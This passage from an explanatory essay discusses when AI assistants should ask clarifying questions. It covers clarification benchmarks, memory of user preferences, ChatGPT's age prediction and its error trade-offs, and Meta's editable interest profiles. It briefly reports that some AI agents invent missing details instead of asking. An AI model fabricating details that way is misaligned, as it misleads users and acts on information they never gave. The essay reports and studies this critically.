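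To test whether asking questions recovered the missing information, the researchers removed details from complete requests. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article." A simulated user knew the original request but revealed a detail only when the model asked for it. The test measured both whether a model asked questions and how many details it recovered per question.

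The researchers also trained a model by comparing alternative questions at each stage of a conversation. The training rewarded questions that recovered details immediately or led to a better final answer. The model asked for the missing information for over 88% of vague requests and did not ask too often about complete ones.

The benchmark counts asking as the correct response to every vague request, but a model can sometimes do better by answering, so the low rate of questions does not mean that the models were wrong every time they didn't ask. If Nadia asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget, three suggestions at different prices may help her more than a question. A poor recommendation does little harm, because she can reply with her budget. The low rate of questions is more worrying for assistants that send messages or spend money.

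Other tests have found that models ask too little. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), an earlier benchmark found this bias in ten models, and it got worse as conversations grew longer. Another found that when AI agents used software tools, they tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Instructing a model to ask may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards deciding when to ask separately from asking useful questions. It checks whether the user's reply to each question makes the correct answer more likely, and at the end it rewards or penalizes the model according to whether the request was ambiguous.

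*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) introduces a benchmark closer to the decision rule. It measures regret, which is how much value a model's choices lose compared with those of a strong reference strategy. A model can lose value by answering too early, asking something that doesn't help, or continuing to ask once the user's meaning is clear.

These tests use simulated users or known correct answers, so they can't show how real people react to questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that answering an assistant's questions may make people feel that it understands them, which could affect how much they rely on its advice. If so, people could rate an assistant more highly for asking questions even when their answers don't improve its advice.

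### Remembering when to ask

The burden of a question, q, depends on the person and the situation. Nadia might want her assistant to reschedule work meetings without asking but check with her before writing to her sister. The October 2026 benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?* tested whether assistants could learn such preferences from users' reactions over four simulated months.

Li and colleagues gave each simulated user 14 preferences, with separate settings for work and personal life. The preferences covered how much the assistant should explain, when it should act alone, and how it should ask for missing information. The users never named their preferred settings.

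The earlier results from this benchmark were about preferences that changed. The table shows how often assistants chose the right setting overall, and how often they got both settings right when a user wanted different behavior at work and at home.

| What the assistant had | Correct setting | Correct at both work and home |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% |
| Three systems that search stored memories | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% |
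| A file of notes that it always read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% |
| The correct preference | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Random choices would have found the correct setting 45.2% of the time, so most of the assistants had learned very little. The search systems again did no better than assistants with no memory. In a sample of decisions, they retrieved an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, while the notes file contained one in 60 of 111 cases.

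Assistants were worse at choosing how to act than how to write. They did worst on preferences about asking for information and handling several topics, where they were right 34–44% of the time.

Assistants sometimes failed to follow a preference even when they had correctly identified it. For five of the 30 settings, only 60% of responses followed the preference well when the assistant had been told it and had selected it correctly, compared with 95% for the other settings. Two of the five concerned how to ask for missing information, and for these the assistants mostly asked too little and guessed instead.

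A language model played all four users, whose personalities came from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Real people may state their preferences more plainly, or put up with an assistant's bad habit without objecting. But assistants that had been told the preferences chose almost perfectly, which suggests that it would help to let users state when they want to be asked and to include those instructions every time the assistant makes a decision.

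### ChatGPT's guesses about age

In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction to decide which accounts should have protections for teenagers. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model considers how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics they discuss. These signals are ambiguous, since a teacher who prepares algebra lessons in the evening could look much like a student doing homework.

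In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version with study tools and stricter limits on sensitive content. The system automatically moves people into this version if it estimates they are under 18, even if they signed up with an adult's birth date.

When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it applies the teen protections, a policy it had announced in *Building towards age prediction*. This is a version of the decision rule that weighs two kinds of mistake. If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as harmful as treating an adult as a minor, the system should apply the protections whenever the chance that the user is a minor exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Most people just above that threshold would be adults, so the system can wrongly restrict many adults even when it works as designed.

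OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at one point misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. The rate may have changed since. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders still don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in.

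There is no comparable figure for adults whom the system mistakes for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this has happened to some users, but such complaints can't show how common the error is.

Even a low error rate for adults could affect many people, because most users are adults. The following hypothetical example assumes a million accounts and a system that misses 12% of minors, as in the newspaper report. The other rates are invented.

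| Accounts belonging to minors | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 88,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 88,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 44,000 | 47,500 | 52% |

In the last row, the system is right about 95% of adults and 88% of minors, but most of the people it flags are adults. OpenAI could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more minors. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy* explains that changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

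Adults can appeal if the system moves them into the teen version. They receive an email and a prompt to verify their age, and they can see their age category in the settings but can't edit it there. The verification company Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Once Persona has confirmed someone's age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Some adults TechRadar quoted objected to giving up privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake.

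The appeal may be hardest for young adults. According to Educated Guesswork, systems that estimate age from a face usually require a person to look two to five years older than the legal limit, and most of the adults they reject are between 18 and 25. So a 19-year-old might need an ID, and about 9% of US adults have no valid driver's license. These figures describe such systems in general, not how Persona performs for OpenAI.

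Appeals also correct only one kind of error, which is giving an adult the teen version. A 16-year-old with an adult account has little reason to report the mistake. Some adults will also put up with the restrictions instead of sending a selfie, so even a complete record of successful appeals would undercount the errors.

### Profiles that users can edit

Meta's CLEAR system lets people edit their interests in ordinary language on pages such as Instagram's "Your Algorithm." Users rated most of the displayed interests as accurate, but they can correct the rest and add things the system could not have inferred. Nadia could remove "toddlers" and add "quiet mountain trails."

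Guo and colleagues explain that CLEAR stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority. Without this separation, it could infer "toddlers" again from the same old videos and undo Nadia's correction. CLEAR also doesn't need events in her history to support her new interest. It uses her wording to search for matching videos, helps them compete with other recommendations and can reserve some of the top positions for them.

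Among users who watched more than ten videos after adding new interests, the average user received at least one matching video the same day for 79.6% of those interests. A separate judge model examined the videos themselves and rated 87.2% of the recommendations attributed to such interests as on topic.

The edits clearly had an effect, but the 79.6% overstates it, because one matching video is a low standard and some would have appeared anyway. To measure the effect, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with parts of the system switched off. Switching off all the parts lowered the share of new interests that received a matching video the same day by 33.5 percentage points. This suggests that around 45% would have received one without special treatment, although the experiment defined a match slightly more narrowly.

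People liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. This resembles the conflict between clicks and stated wishes, though the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways. If Meta judged the edits only by viewing time, it could conclude that people had asked for the wrong things.

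Removing an interest is harder to evaluate. People have doubted such controls since at least 2022, when the Mozilla Foundation published *Does this button work?*, a report by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky. Its subtitle called YouTube's user controls "ineffective."

Meta filters out interests that users have removed, and it tested also lowering the ranking of similar videos that the filter misses. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared in recommendations by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% at 28 days.

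These are relative reductions, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often removed interests reappeared under the old filter. If half of them came back on the same day, 44% would still come back under the new one. If 5% came back, the new figure would be 4.4%. The experiment shows that the change helped, but not whether someone who removes an interest can expect to stop seeing it.

### How many people make corrections?

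Guo and colleagues also don't report what share of users edit their interests. It may be small, since only 17% of the Americans in the older study by Bashir and colleagues had edited their Google or Facebook interests. Torney and Radesky similarly say that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

If everyone has the same number of wrong labels and 17% of people remove half of theirs, more than 91% of the errors will remain. A company therefore shouldn't treat an unedited profile as one the user has approved. It also shouldn't train its system only on the corrections it receives, because people who edit their profiles may differ from those who don't.

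Instagram's editing page is easier to understand than a list of hundreds of advertising interests, and edits there have a visible effect, so more people may use it. With an assistant, people can also correct their profile during a conversation, without opening a settings page. For example, if it suggests a steep trail, Nadia can reply that she prefers flat ones.

Whether people correct mistakes affects when an assistant should ask. At 77% confidence, suggesting a trail without asking was better for a single weekend, because the average loss from mistakes was about 0.25 and the loss from asking was 0.3. If the assistant uses the same guess for ten weekends and Nadia never corrects it, the average loss from mistakes rises to about 2.5. The loss from asking her once would still be only 0.3 if the assistant remembered her answer. If she always corrected the first mistake, the average loss from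 mistakes would stay at about 0.25, and the assistant could skip the question.
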